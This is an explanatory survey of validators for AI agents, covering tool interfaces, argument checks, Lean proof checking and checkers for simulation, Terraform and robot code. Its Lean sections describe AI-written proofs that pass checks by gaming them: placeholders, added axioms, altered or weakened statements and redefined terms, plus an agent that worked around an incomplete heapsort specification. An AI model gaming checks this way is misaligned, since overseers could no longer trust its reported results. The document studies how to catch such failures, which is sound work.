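The judges compared each answer with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contains no temperature, so they could not tell a right temperature from a wrong one. As a group, they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the planted argument. The text match looked for words from the reference, which an answer about the wrong city can still contain.

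Gurram tested only judges that could not see the correct tool result, which made the test hard. A judge that could see it might do much better. But people often give a judge only the request and the agent's closing message, and a message that reports fixing the wrong file reads just like one that reports fixing the right file.

### The same actions as tools and as commands

The form of an interface can also change which calls an agent makes. In coding runs, named tools mainly prevented malformed commands and broken edits. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) looked for wider effects in three text environments for household chores, web shopping and school science.

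Each environment had two interfaces, MCP tools and commands, generated from the same list of possible actions. To walk to a desk, a model using MCP called the tool `alfworld__go` with the destination "desk 1", while a model using commands wrote `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`. The scaffold translated both into the same action and ran it the same way.

Shi and colleagues divide an interface into three parts. Presentation is how the model learns which actions are available. Expression, which they call realization, is the form in which the model has to write its choice, together with the program that reads it. Feedback is how results and errors are returned to the model.

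One experiment tested all eight combinations of MCP and command versions of these parts at fixed points in the tasks. When Qwen3-32B worked on chores with the MCP presentation, switching only the expression to commands raised the share of unreadable responses from 1 to 87 percent. But in complete runs with the full command interface, only 5.7 percent of that model's attempts failed for any reason. The fixed-point experiment used more random sampling and did not hand-pick a typical run, so it is better evidence of where an interface can break than of how often it does.

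In complete runs, the better interface depended on the model and the environment. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 on chores with MCP and 56.7 with commands, but on web shopping it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. The gap on chores was an outlier, since the two interfaces scored within about 10 points of each other in the other 17 combinations of model and environment. Commands did better in 10 of the 18 combinations and MCP in 8.

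### Keeping the decision and correcting its wording

Sometimes a model chooses a sensible action but writes it incorrectly. In one shopping task, the agent had to select a cushion size whose name used apostrophes as inch marks. It put the name inside a quoted command, where apostrophes also mark the start and end of text. The command was still valid, but it lost the apostrophes and the target became `18x18`. This caused an error only because the page had no button with that name.

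DART, Shi and colleagues' repair method, starts after a failed call that has changed nothing in the environment. The model first states its next action in a neutral format, and the scaffold checks that the action is currently possible. The model then writes the action in the form the interface requires. The scaffold translates this call back into the neutral format and runs it only if the operation and every argument match the stated action. If they don't, the model gets one chance to correct the wording. In the cushion example, the first rewrite lost the apostrophes again, but the correction kept them.

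DART raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested with it, in all three environments and with both interfaces. The gains ranged from 0.8 points on shopping with commands to 9.0 on chores with MCP. Only four repairs reached the final correction and three of them succeeded, so that step contributed little. Most repairs worked as soon as the model had stated an action and written it out again. In stating the action, the model may sometimes have picked a better one instead of rewording the old one. DART also uses two or three model calls where an ordinary retry uses one, and the extra attempt may explain part of the gain.

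These scores are weak evidence about coding. The commands were invented for the experiment, whereas models have seen `grep` and `git` many times in training. Each command performed one action from a short list, so the models could not chain programs together as they do in a real shell. On coding tasks, Xu and colleagues found similar resolve rates across six interfaces, and Alier Forment and colleagues counted three failures in 19 runs both with MCP and with the command line.

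The check inside DART should carry over better, at least to tools with a few named arguments. An editing tool could compare the path and text it is about to use with those the model stated. A long shell script is harder to translate back into a single intended action. DART also cannot correct a bad decision, such as choosing the wrong file to edit.

### Checking arguments before the call runs

A scaffold can also check a call's arguments before running the call. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which an agent tries out its tool calls before making real ones. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists, that no required argument is missing and that each value has the right type. A helper language model then checks for values that have the right type but the wrong meaning. For example, a stock-price tool may accept any text as its `symbol`, although its description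 specifies a ticker. "Apple Inc." passes the fixed rules, but the helper model should reject it because the ticker is AAPL.

In a test of single tool calls, Gecko accepted every correct argument. It caught every error of form but only 63 to 71 percent of the errors of meaning, depending on the helper model.

The argument check added little to the agent's overall success. On a set of longer tasks, GPT-4o solved 61.0 percent without Gecko and 72.0 percent with it. Removing the argument check from Gecko lowered the success rate to 70.5 percent. Removing the feedback on whether the rehearsal had completed the whole task lowered it to 61.5 percent, so almost all of the gain depended on that feedback.

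*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for coding agents that needs no language model. Before a command runs, StateMirror works out which files, modules and functions it relies on and looks for them in the project. In one example, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that contains only `Env`. The researchers had found that about 8 percent of the tool calls in 4,398 older runs referred to something that didn't exist. StateMirror's warnings were right 94 percent of the time, and its reported scores imply that it caught about 72 percent of the bad calls. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds.

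On 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8 percent and tokens by 11.8 percent, but the agents did not solve more tasks, probably because most of the calls it targets would have failed with an error message anyway. Shan and colleagues deliberately leave out calls that run successfully but do the wrong thing.

Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with the user's request, which would catch a call that used Manchester when the user had said London. In coding, the request often doesn't contain the right argument. For example, the shop's owner asked for a discount on orders of 100 euros but didn't mention a file.

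### A path that exists but leads to the wrong file

Suppose the shop's project also has a folder called `legacy`, with an old copy of `pricing.py` that the website no longer uses. The agent has moved into that folder to read something and then forgets where it is. It asks its editing tool to replace `total > 100` with `total >= 100` in `pricing.py`. The file exists and contains the text exactly once, so every check on form and existence passes. A permissive tool returns:

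```
Edit successful.
```

The agent now tests its repair from the same folder:

```
python -c "from pricing import discount_percent; print(discount_percent(100))"
10
```

Python looks in the current folder first, so it loads the old copy that the agent has just edited. The agent sees the right number and reports that the bug is fixed, but on the website an order of 100 euros still gets no discount.

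A tool that reports the resolved target, meaning the file it actually changed, could return this instead:

```
edited: /shop/legacy/pricing.py, line 2
requested: pricing.py, from current folder /shop/legacy
other files with this name: /shop/pricing.py
-    if total > 100:
+    if total >= 100:
```

The first line contains the fact the agent lacked, and the third shows where it probably meant to go. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that if a tool leaves out details such as the scope of a search, the call still runs, but the agent may misread the result.

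The agent still has to notice the path, and Kraishan's results suggest that it often won't. A stricter tool could reject the edit with an error that lists both files, and require a full path. This would replace a silent failure with an explicit error, which agents handle well. But many projects contain dozens of files with the same name, such as Python's `__init__.py`, so the tool would reject many correct edits. Requiring a path from the top of the project for every edit avoids having to guess which short names are risky. The agent could still write the full path of the wrong file, but it would no longer edit the wrong file because it forgot which folder it was in.

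## The Lean proof checker as a validator

An agent that edits the right file can still write a test that passes on wrong work. Lean's proof checker leaves much less room for that because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. An agent can therefore guess repeatedly, and its wrong guesses will fail. The agent may still prove a different statement from the one requested, and much of the design of Lean tools is about catching that.

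### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, as the main reason to use Lean. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026) puts Mathlib at more than 250,000 theorems, all of which a new proof can cite.

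*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes far too many steps to write by hand, so people and agents mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split this into cases". Each tactic is a program that works out the small steps, and some are complicated enough to contain bugs. Lean therefore passes the finished steps to a small program called the kernel, which checks every one. A faulty tactic can waste an agent's time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

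Here is a theorem in two lines. The first says that x + y equals y + x for any two natural numbers, and the second attempts a proof:

```
theorem swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation by computing both sides. It would prove 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but here x and y have no values, so the two sides do not come out the same and the tactic fails. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, built a checker called LeanProbe that writes the diagnostic into the code, next to the tactic that failed. For this attempt the agent would see roughly the following:

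```
theorem swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  /- proof state:
       x y : Nat
       ⊢ x + y = y + x -/
  rfl
  /- error: tactic 'rfl' failed -/
```

The line that starts with `⊢` is the goal, the claim the agent still has to prove. If the agent replaces `rfl` with `exact Nat.add_comm x y`, which cites a theorem from Lean's library, Lean accepts the proof. The proof covers every pair of natural numbers, whereas a property-based test would have tried a few hundred pairs.

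### The tools an agent gets

Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the tools of lean-lsp-mcp, an open-source project that connects agents to Lean through MCP. These are the main ones:

| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `lean_goal` | The goal at a given place in the proof |
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | Errors and warnings from compiling the file |
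| `lean_multi_attempt` | The results of several proof attempts at once |
| `lean_leansearch` | Library theorems that match a query |
| `lean_loogle` | Library theorems whose statements have a given form |
| `lean_run_code` | The result of running a separate piece of Lean |
| `lean_build` | The result of building the whole project |

The agent first writes a proof sketch in ordinary words. It then turns each step into a formal claim followed by `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept the claim without a proof. Lean still checks everything around the placeholders, so the agent can check whether the steps would prove the theorem before proving any of them. The agent then replaces the placeholders with proofs one at a time, reading the diagnostics after each.

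The diagnostics tool returns 0 for a clean file, 1 for an error and 2 for a warning. Like a shell's exit code, this number can be misleading, because the tool returns 2 both for a finished proof with a style warning and for an unfinished proof that still contains `sorry`. Ax-Prover therefore counts a 2 as success only if the file has no `sorry`. A separate agent, the Verifier, compiles the file again at the end because the proving agent sometimes stopped while errors remained.

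On 100 hard competition problems, the proving agent made about 101 tool calls per problem. Roughly 37 were edits, 31 were requests for diagnostics, 10 were library searches and 8 were requests for the goal. `lean_multi_attempt` was not among the agent's ten most-used tools.

With this system, Sonnet 4 proved 51 percent of 300 competition problems, compared with 5 percent on its own. On problems from an abstract algebra textbook, the figures were 64 and 8 percent. We can infer little from these gaps about any single tool, because the model on its own had to write the entire proof in one attempt and never saw an error message.

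### Keeping failed attempts out of later checks

Proving something in Lean usually takes many attempts, so the speed of each check matters. Starting Lean afresh for each check is slow because Lean has to reload Mathlib. In a test by Xin and colleagues, checking a proof with a fresh start took a median of 5.1 seconds, compared with about one second for two services that kept Mathlib loaded. All three methods gave the same verdict on each of 5,000 proofs.

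LeanProbe also saves the results of earlier work in the same file. Suppose a file contains theorems A, B and C, and the agent is working on B. LeanProbe checks the imports and A once and stores the resulting environment, which contains everything Lean has accepted so far. Each attempt at B starts from this environment. If an attempt fails, the agent gets the diagnostic and the environment stays unchanged. Once Lean accepts a complete proof of B, LeanProbe adds B to the environment and the agent can move on to C.

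In a persistent shell, leftovers from earlier commands can make a test pass. With LeanProbe, a helper theorem from an abandoned attempt to prove B cannot support the proof of C, because it was never added to the environment. In a benchmark with short files of five theorems and ten attempts each, LeanProbe took 2.3 to 4.8 seconds per file, compared with 22.6 to 68 seconds for rechecking from the top each time.

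In Milikić and colleagues' system, an agent can stop repairing a theorem once it passes LeanProbe's fast check. The system accepts the work only after an ordinary Lean build of the requested file or project, followed by a scan for placeholders and unapproved assumptions. The fast check covers one theorem in a stored environment, so it can't show that the rest of the project still builds. The system also guards against an agent that relies on a text search and moves on because it no longer finds the word `sorry`, even though Lean still reports unproved goals.

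### A file can compile without proving the theorem

Lean compiles each of these three files, although none of them proves that x + y equals y + x:

```
-- File 1: a placeholder instead of a proof
theorem swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  sorry

-- File 2: the claim itself, taken as an axiom
axiom assumed (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x
theorem swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := assumed x y

-- File 3: a different claim under the same name
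theorem swap (x : Nat) : x + x = x + x := by
  rfl
```

The first file produces a warning. The second contains a valid deduction from an assumption that makes the conclusion immediate. The third contains a correct proof of a trivial statement.

AXLE, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math, has a `check` tool that compiles a file and reports errors and warnings. Its separate `verify_proof` tool also needs a second file, which holds the statement that the agent was supposed to prove. It rejects the agent's file if the theorem differs from that statement, if the proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, or if it uses any axiom apart from three standard ones in Lean's library. It also rejects code marked `unsafe`, which can bypass the kernel. Xin and colleagues describe placeholders, added axioms and altered statements as common failures in AI-written proofs.

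The axiom check also covers theorems outside the agent's own file. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems, and `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, appears on this list as an axiom. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) used the list on 100 proof tasks from real software projects. In six of them, a proof could inherit a placeholder that the project's developers had left in an earlier theorem, so an agent could complete its own part correctly and still produce a result that depends on an unproved claim.

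AXLE assumes that whatever Lean has already loaded went through the kernel in the normal way. Stricter tools, such as Comparator and SafeVerify, check this again but are much slower. The median time per proof is 96 seconds for Comparator and 10 seconds for SafeVerify, against 1 second for `verify_proof`. Xin and colleagues consider `verify_proof` suitable for users who are not trying to cheat, and recommend the stricter tools for untrusted code.

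In a comparison on 1,000 requests from real use, `verify_proof` and Comparator agreed on all 938 that Comparator finished in time. This is limited evidence against false passes, because both tools rejected 880 of the 938, and only the other 58 could have revealed one. If one acceptance in twenty were wrong, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding no false pass among 58. SafeVerify disagreed on seven requests. The other two tools accepted these proofs, but SafeVerify rejected them because of the internal names of helper theorems.

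Lwin's system adds a reviewer for proofs that pass the automatic checks. The reviewer is a new model session that receives the task and the proof but not the conversation in which the agent wrote it. It compiles the proof again and looks for weakened statements, unsupported assumptions and redefined terms. Redefining a term can make a theorem much easier to prove without changing its wording. For example, the greatest element of a set has to belong to the set and be at least as large as everything else in it, but an agent's file could redefine "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set".

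The reviewer's approval applies to only one version of the file, which the system identifies by a digest, a short code computed from the contents. This guards against a mismatch that occurred in 5 of 97 cases, where the proof on disk was not the one the agent had submitted.

On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, the reviewer approved every proof from the system with Claude Opus 5, 662 in the first round and the other 10 in a second. Review cost $1.20 of the average $4.72 per problem. The paper does not compare results with and without the reviewer, so the benefit of this spending is unclear. The reviewer also comes from the same model family as the agent and may misread a statement in the same way.

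### Which tools help an agent prove more

The most careful comparison of Lean tools is in LeanFlow, where Milikić and colleagues asked agents to complete formal versions of two mathematics papers, one on Pythagorean triples and one on the Cramér–Wold theorem in probability. They gave the agent either specialised Lean tools or only a terminal, from which it could still compile and search. They also either let it work freely or gave it one theorem at a time from a queue that recorded its failed attempts. The table shows how many model calls each run needed, with a limit of 2,000.

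| Paper | Model | Queue and Lean tools | Lean tools only | Queue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | Kimi K2.6 | 1,043 | failed | 1,561 | failed |
| Cramér–Wold | Kimi K2.6 | 1,278 | failed | failed | failed |
| Pythagorean triples | GPT-5.5 | 258 | 568 | 277 | 984 |
| Cramér–Wold | GPT-5.5 | 495 | 448 | 959 | 476 |

Kimi never finished a paper without the queue, and on the second paper it also needed the Lean tools. GPT-5.5 finished both papers with only a terminal. Each entry is a single run, and some differences look like chance. For instance, adding the queue to the terminal doubled GPT-5.5's calls on Cramér–Wold. On 145 shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 81.2 percent of the proofs with the full system and 80.6 percent with only a terminal.

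*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, removed an agent's tools one at a time on 72 problems. It reports that success stayed close to its usual level when the agent lost either Loogle, which searches by form, or its interactive Lean session. The agent could still search the library's files as text and build the project to see errors.

In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs with loops and changing variables, and prove in Lean that the programs meet a specification. Early experiments suggested that the agents were failing because they did not know Lean's library well enough, so the researchers added two search tools, Loogle and LeanExplore. Pass rates did not improve, and the agents used more computation because they spent extra turns searching and summarising what they found.

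Search quality may explain this. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) compared search tools on a set of difficult algebra problems, using Claude Code with Sonnet 5. Without a dedicated search tool, the agent relied on `grep` and its memory of Mathlib, and proved 34.0 percent of the problems. It proved 27.3 percent with LeanExplore, 30.7 percent with the first version of Lean Finder, and 39.3 percent with the second. A mediocre search tool can be worse than none because reading its results uses up part of the agent's budget.

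Search matters more when the agent has no other way to look things up. *LeanCat* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro on category theory problems, both with search and with all search forbidden. With search, the agent solved 17.5 percent of the medium problems and a few hard ones, compared with 7.5 percent and none without it. This fits the other findings, because the agents in *AutoformBench* and *Lean Finder V2* that lacked a special search tool could still search the library's text.

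Compiler feedback seems consistently useful. In *LeanCat*, the agent without search solved 12.0 percent of all problems when it could read error messages and revise its proof, compared with 8.0 percent when it had four independent attempts. *FormalProofBench* (2026) found a modest correlation between how often models ran code and how much they proved, though GPT-5 did well with very few runs. Weaker models sometimes searched repeatedly for theorems that do not exist.

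When a Lean proof fails, the checker reports an error, usually at the step that went wrong, and the agent can work on that step. The error keeps the agent from being falsely reassured, as happened with the weak tests in Lin and colleagues' repair experiment.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

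The verification followed four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof.

1. The formal statement has to be right. People had settled this one well in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, and the version in Mathlib had passed review by experts in Lean and number theory.
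2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and no other. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

Using more than one checker guards against bugs in the kernel. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Two of the additional checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported file of plain data, so no code hidden in the proof could have interfered with them.

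Sutherland (2026) kept a public log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof had 175,187 modules and depended only on the three standard axioms. The unpacked export was about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.

The log also separates tool failures from faults in the proof. The checker lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not handle one of the proof's definitions, and the log records that they declined to give a verdict. A scaffold that treated every nonzero exit code as a rejection would have reported a flaw in a correct proof.

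A proof of this size can be difficult just to compile. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had asked the author to look at. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a single line: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part one half. A mathematician can compare that line with a textbook, although its meaning also depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function. No proof checker can make this comparison, because the textbook's statement is not written in Lean.

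It is easy to make small errors in a formal statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles. Someone would eventually notice this mistake, because no agent can prove a false statement.

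A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof goes through. Suppose the owner of the shop gives members 5 euros off and wants a guarantee that no price ever drops below zero. An agent writes:

```
theorem price_not_negative (price : Nat) : 0 ≤ price - 5 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts the proof. But for natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the theorem holds for any discount. If the shop's website uses ordinary subtraction, a member who buys a 3-euro item is still charged minus 2 euros.

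Long definitions make such errors harder to find. Axiom Math announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to a Xena post, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so.

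Automatic review helps catch formal statements that don't match the original paper. LeanFlow has a second model compare each statement with the paper before any proving starts. When Milikić and colleagues skipped this step for the paper on Pythagorean triples, the draft compiled but described functions on whole numbers where the paper had polynomials. With the review, the draft matched the paper. The researchers still had experts confirm the statements afterwards, because no automatic method can guarantee a match.

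In software, the statement to be proved is a specification, and if it is incomplete, the checker can accept a program that nobody intended. Gloeckle and colleagues had an agent write and verify heapsort, an efficient sorting method that repeatedly rearranges part of a list. They had written the specification for the rearranging step with help from a language model, but forgot to require that the rest of the list stay unchanged. Without that condition, the agent could not prove that the list ended up sorted, so it put a second, slower sorting method inside the first. The program did sort, and the checker accepted every proof. The researchers discovered the extra code only when they read the program and found a comment explaining it. After they added the missing condition, the agent produced a proper heapsort.

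A prover can expose some bad specifications by itself. In the same study, agents were allowed to prove that no program could satisfy a task's specification, and most of the models did so for 12 tasks in one benchmark. Such proofs catch impossible specifications but not ones that are too weak, because some program can always satisfy those.

Many programs are written in a language other than Lean, so a Lean proof may cover only a model of the program. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division checks Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a version written in Lean, then run differential tests to compare that version with the production code. The proofs cover every input to the Lean version, but the production code is compared with it only on the inputs tested.

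## Validators for simulation scripts and other specialised languages

Few languages have a checker as strict as Lean's. Scientists, engineers and cloud administrators often write in domain-specific languages, small languages made for one kind of work. An agent writing in one usually has weaker checks, such as a parser that checks syntax, a simulator, or a company's own rules, and each of these accepts some incorrect work.

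A script for LAMMPS, a program that simulates how atoms move, can run without an error and still describe the wrong experiment. A script sets the units, builds a crystal, chooses a formula for the forces between atoms and starts the simulation. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) presents a four-stage validator for such scripts and applies it to 240 of them, written by eight models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5.

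### Four stages, from text to physics

| Stage | What it does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Removes comments, expands loops, replaces variables with numbers | Expressions that have no value | Wrong numbers |
| Parser | Compares each command with a grammar | Invented commands, malformed arguments | Commands in the wrong order |
| Short run | Runs LAMMPS for 10 steps | Wrong order, unusable force formulas | Later crashes, wrong physics |
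| Expert check | A person compares the settings with a checklist for the task | Wrong sizes, temperatures, time steps and heating rates | Anything not on the checklist |

Some models tried to set a projectile moving with `velocity ... add`, a command that does not exist. A grammar can catch this kind of error. GPT-5.4 often placed `run_style` before the command that creates the simulation box. Each line was well formed, so the parser accepted the script, and the error appeared only when LAMMPS ran it.

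If the short run fails, the validator replaces the force formula with `pair_style zero`, which computes no forces, and runs the script again. It does this because models often used the wrong variant of the formula, and LAMMPS stops at that error before it reaches any others. If the second run succeeds, the formula was the only thing stopping the script. On a task that involved heating nickel, 31 scripts ran only after this replacement, and 17 of them were otherwise correct.

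### When a clean run is good evidence

Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. The tasks were to hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure, to heat nickel from 300 to 2,500 kelvin, and to fire a niobium projectile across a small gap into a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second. The table shows how many of the 80 scripts for each task passed.

| Task | Passed the parser | Ran as written | Correct as written |
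|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Heating nickel | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 11 | 1 |

Scripts that ran as written were usually correct on the first two tasks, but 10 of the 11 that ran on the impact task were wrong. The impact task needs many sizes and positions that fit together, and LAMMPS cannot check them against the request. A clean run is therefore weakest as evidence of correctness on complicated tasks, where users most need that evidence.

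Experts checked the five older models' scripts by hand. For the three newest models, Holbrook and colleagues checked the settings automatically, which they consider less reliable. The newest models' scripts passed the parser 91 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the older models' scripts, but none of the newest models' 30 impact scripts passed the accuracy check.

### A time step in the wrong unit

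Models frequently gave the projectile a speed of 2000, as if LAMMPS expected metres per second. Under the setting `units metal`, it expects ångströms per picosecond, so the right number was 20. The same confusion can affect the time step. Suppose an agent wants to heat nickel in steps of one femtosecond, which is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. After building a crystal at 300 kelvin, its script continues:

```
timestep  1.0e-15
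fix       heat all npt temp 300 2500 0.1 iso 0 0 1
run       220000
```

With `units metal`, time is in picoseconds, so the first line should read `timestep 0.001`. The agent's steps are a trillion times too short. The run should cover 220 picoseconds, but it ends before the atoms have moved noticeably.

Normalisation leaves the number unchanged, and the parser accepts it because `timestep` takes one number. The short run also passes, because a time step that is far too short makes a simulation unusually stable, whereas one that is far too long often makes it fail. Only the expert's checklist, which gives a target value and a tolerance for the time step, reveals the mistake.

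Each task needs its own checklist. Holbrook and colleagues propose checking the simulation's behaviour instead, for instance whether energy and momentum are conserved and whether the temperature reaches its target. Like the rules in property-based tests, these checks would apply to many scripts. Of the three, only the temperature check would catch this error. Atoms that stay put lose no energy or momentum, so the other two would pass, but the target temperature climbs to 2,500 kelvin while the nickel stays near 300. The temperature check would need a run of far more than ten steps, because even a correct script cannot heat nickel that much in ten femtoseconds.

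### Errors measured, not improvement

The researchers packaged the three automatic stages as a tool for Claude Code that returns a separate status for each stage. For each parser error, it gives the line, position, unexpected text and a message. If LAMMPS is not installed, the tool reports this and stops after the parser, so the agent can tell a skipped run from a successful one.

The tool also comes with a list of the parser's known limits. The grammar covers only part of the LAMMPS language, and without the list an agent might "repair" a valid command that the parser does not recognise.

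Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted the three tasks once with the tool, and an expert judged five of the six scripts correct. This does not show that the feedback helped, because there was no matching group without the tool and the first drafts passed the automatic stages with so few errors that the agents had little to repair. Opus 4.7 had also written correct scripts in all 20 of its earlier attempts at the two easier tasks. Its correct impact script gives more reason to think the tool helped, because its ten earlier attempts at that task had all failed, but it is a single run. The study provides good evidence about which errors models make, but very little about how much a validator reduces them.

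The sixth script, which Sonnet wrote for the impact task, passed every automatic stage. However, it multiplied the dimensions by the crystal's spacing one extra time, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction and about 36 times too large in volume.

### Valid form and correct meaning in 18 languages

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap across 18 specialised languages, checking form and meaning separately. Seven models produced output with valid form in 31.4 percent of cases on average, and correct output in 11.6 percent. Most output that a parser accepted was therefore incorrect. The models were mostly small and open, so these rates understate how well the best current agents perform.

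The choice of language accounted for 77 percent of the variation in correctness, and the choice of model for only 8 percent. Models often wrote valid files for behaviour trees, which tell a robot what to do in which order, but only 0.7 percent were correct. The meaning of such a file depends on how its steps are nested and ordered, and a tree can be valid even if it tells the robot to drive through a door before checking whether the door is open.

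Structured Text is an industrial language for the controllers that run factory machines. Zhou and colleagues compiled each program the models wrote, then checked whether it had the required inputs and outputs and the required properties. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed both checks on 12 of 31 tasks, and three of the smaller models each passed on 3.

Stronger models still show the gap when they use Terraform, which sets up cloud services from a text file. Terraform's `validate` command checks whether each service accepts the settings in the file, and its `plan` command then works out what Terraform would create or change. Neither command can check whether the result is what the user wanted. If the shop's owner asks for private storage for invoices and the agent makes the storage public, the file can pass both commands. Catching this mistake requires a third check, a policy that forbids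 public access.

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) applied all three checks to 186 Terraform tasks. GPT-5.4 passed `validate` on 84.9 percent of them but all three checks on only 62.4 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 59.1 and 41.4 percent.

Separate verdicts, unlike a single combined score, also help people judge whether a failure matters. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), about a quarter of GPT-5.4's valid files failed at `plan`. But across all the models tested, 346 of the 413 failures at that stage came from a variable without a value. Users often supply such values in a separate file, so many of these files may have been fine.

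### Checking that nothing else changed

A validator can also compare new code with the code it replaces. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, worked with a German maker of production systems to build one for RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. They gave Llama 3.1 70B short movement routines and asked it to replace an argument such as the speed, add an intermediate movement at an offset from an existing position, or reverse the whole routine.

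The validator checks both the requested change and the rest of the routine. If the task is to add an offset, for example, it reports "No Offset" when the new instruction is missing and "Instruction changed" when the model altered an existing one. Other rules detect extra or missing instructions, changes to the routine's header, and names that break the company's conventions.

The model produced ten answers for each of 1,720 routines. With English prompts, these were the results:

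| Requested change | At least one answer correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an argument | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add an offset | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

The paper reports the first column as the model's accuracy, but a user gets that accuracy only if the validator picks out the correct answer. The validator scored the answers and could be used to discard the bad ones, but it did not send its error messages back to the model.

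The validator's published rules for offsets cover the position and the function but not the distance. In the paper's own example, the requested offset is 200 but the printed answer has 100. That is probably a misprint, but none of the listed rules would catch the same mistake in a real program.

This kind of rule also works only if the scope of the request is known in advance. In the shop, a rule that allowed changes only to `pricing.py` would stop an agent from needlessly rewriting the refund code, but it would also stop the agent from removing the `+ 1` from `invoices.py`, which is necessary for a full repair.

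### Agents with and without a validator

Unlike the LAMMPS study, Jouini's study compares results with and without validator feedback. Two agents with access to documentation wrote Terraform files, first with a single attempt per task and then with up to three retries guided by the validator's errors. With retries, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.4 to 84.4 percent, and that of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller model, rose from 45.7 to 62.9 percent. The average time per task rose from 60 to 98 seconds for GPT-4o and from 36 to 203 seconds for Qwen.

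These gains are large, but each condition ran only once, and the checks that guided the retries also produced the final score. The results show that agents can use the errors to satisfy a validator, which is useful if the validator is right, but they cannot show whether the files improved in ways it does not measure.

After the retries, GPT-4o had fewer failures at `validate` (8, down from 27) and at `plan` (7, down from 19), but more at the policy check (14, up from 9), because files that had failed at earlier stages now reached the policy check and failed there. An agent that sees only the first failing stage should expect new errors after a successful repair.

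The result for hardware design is less favourable. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested models on circuits written in Verilog, with and without a compiler and a simulator. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |
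| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0 | 45.7 |
| MiniMax | 23.9 | 23.6 |
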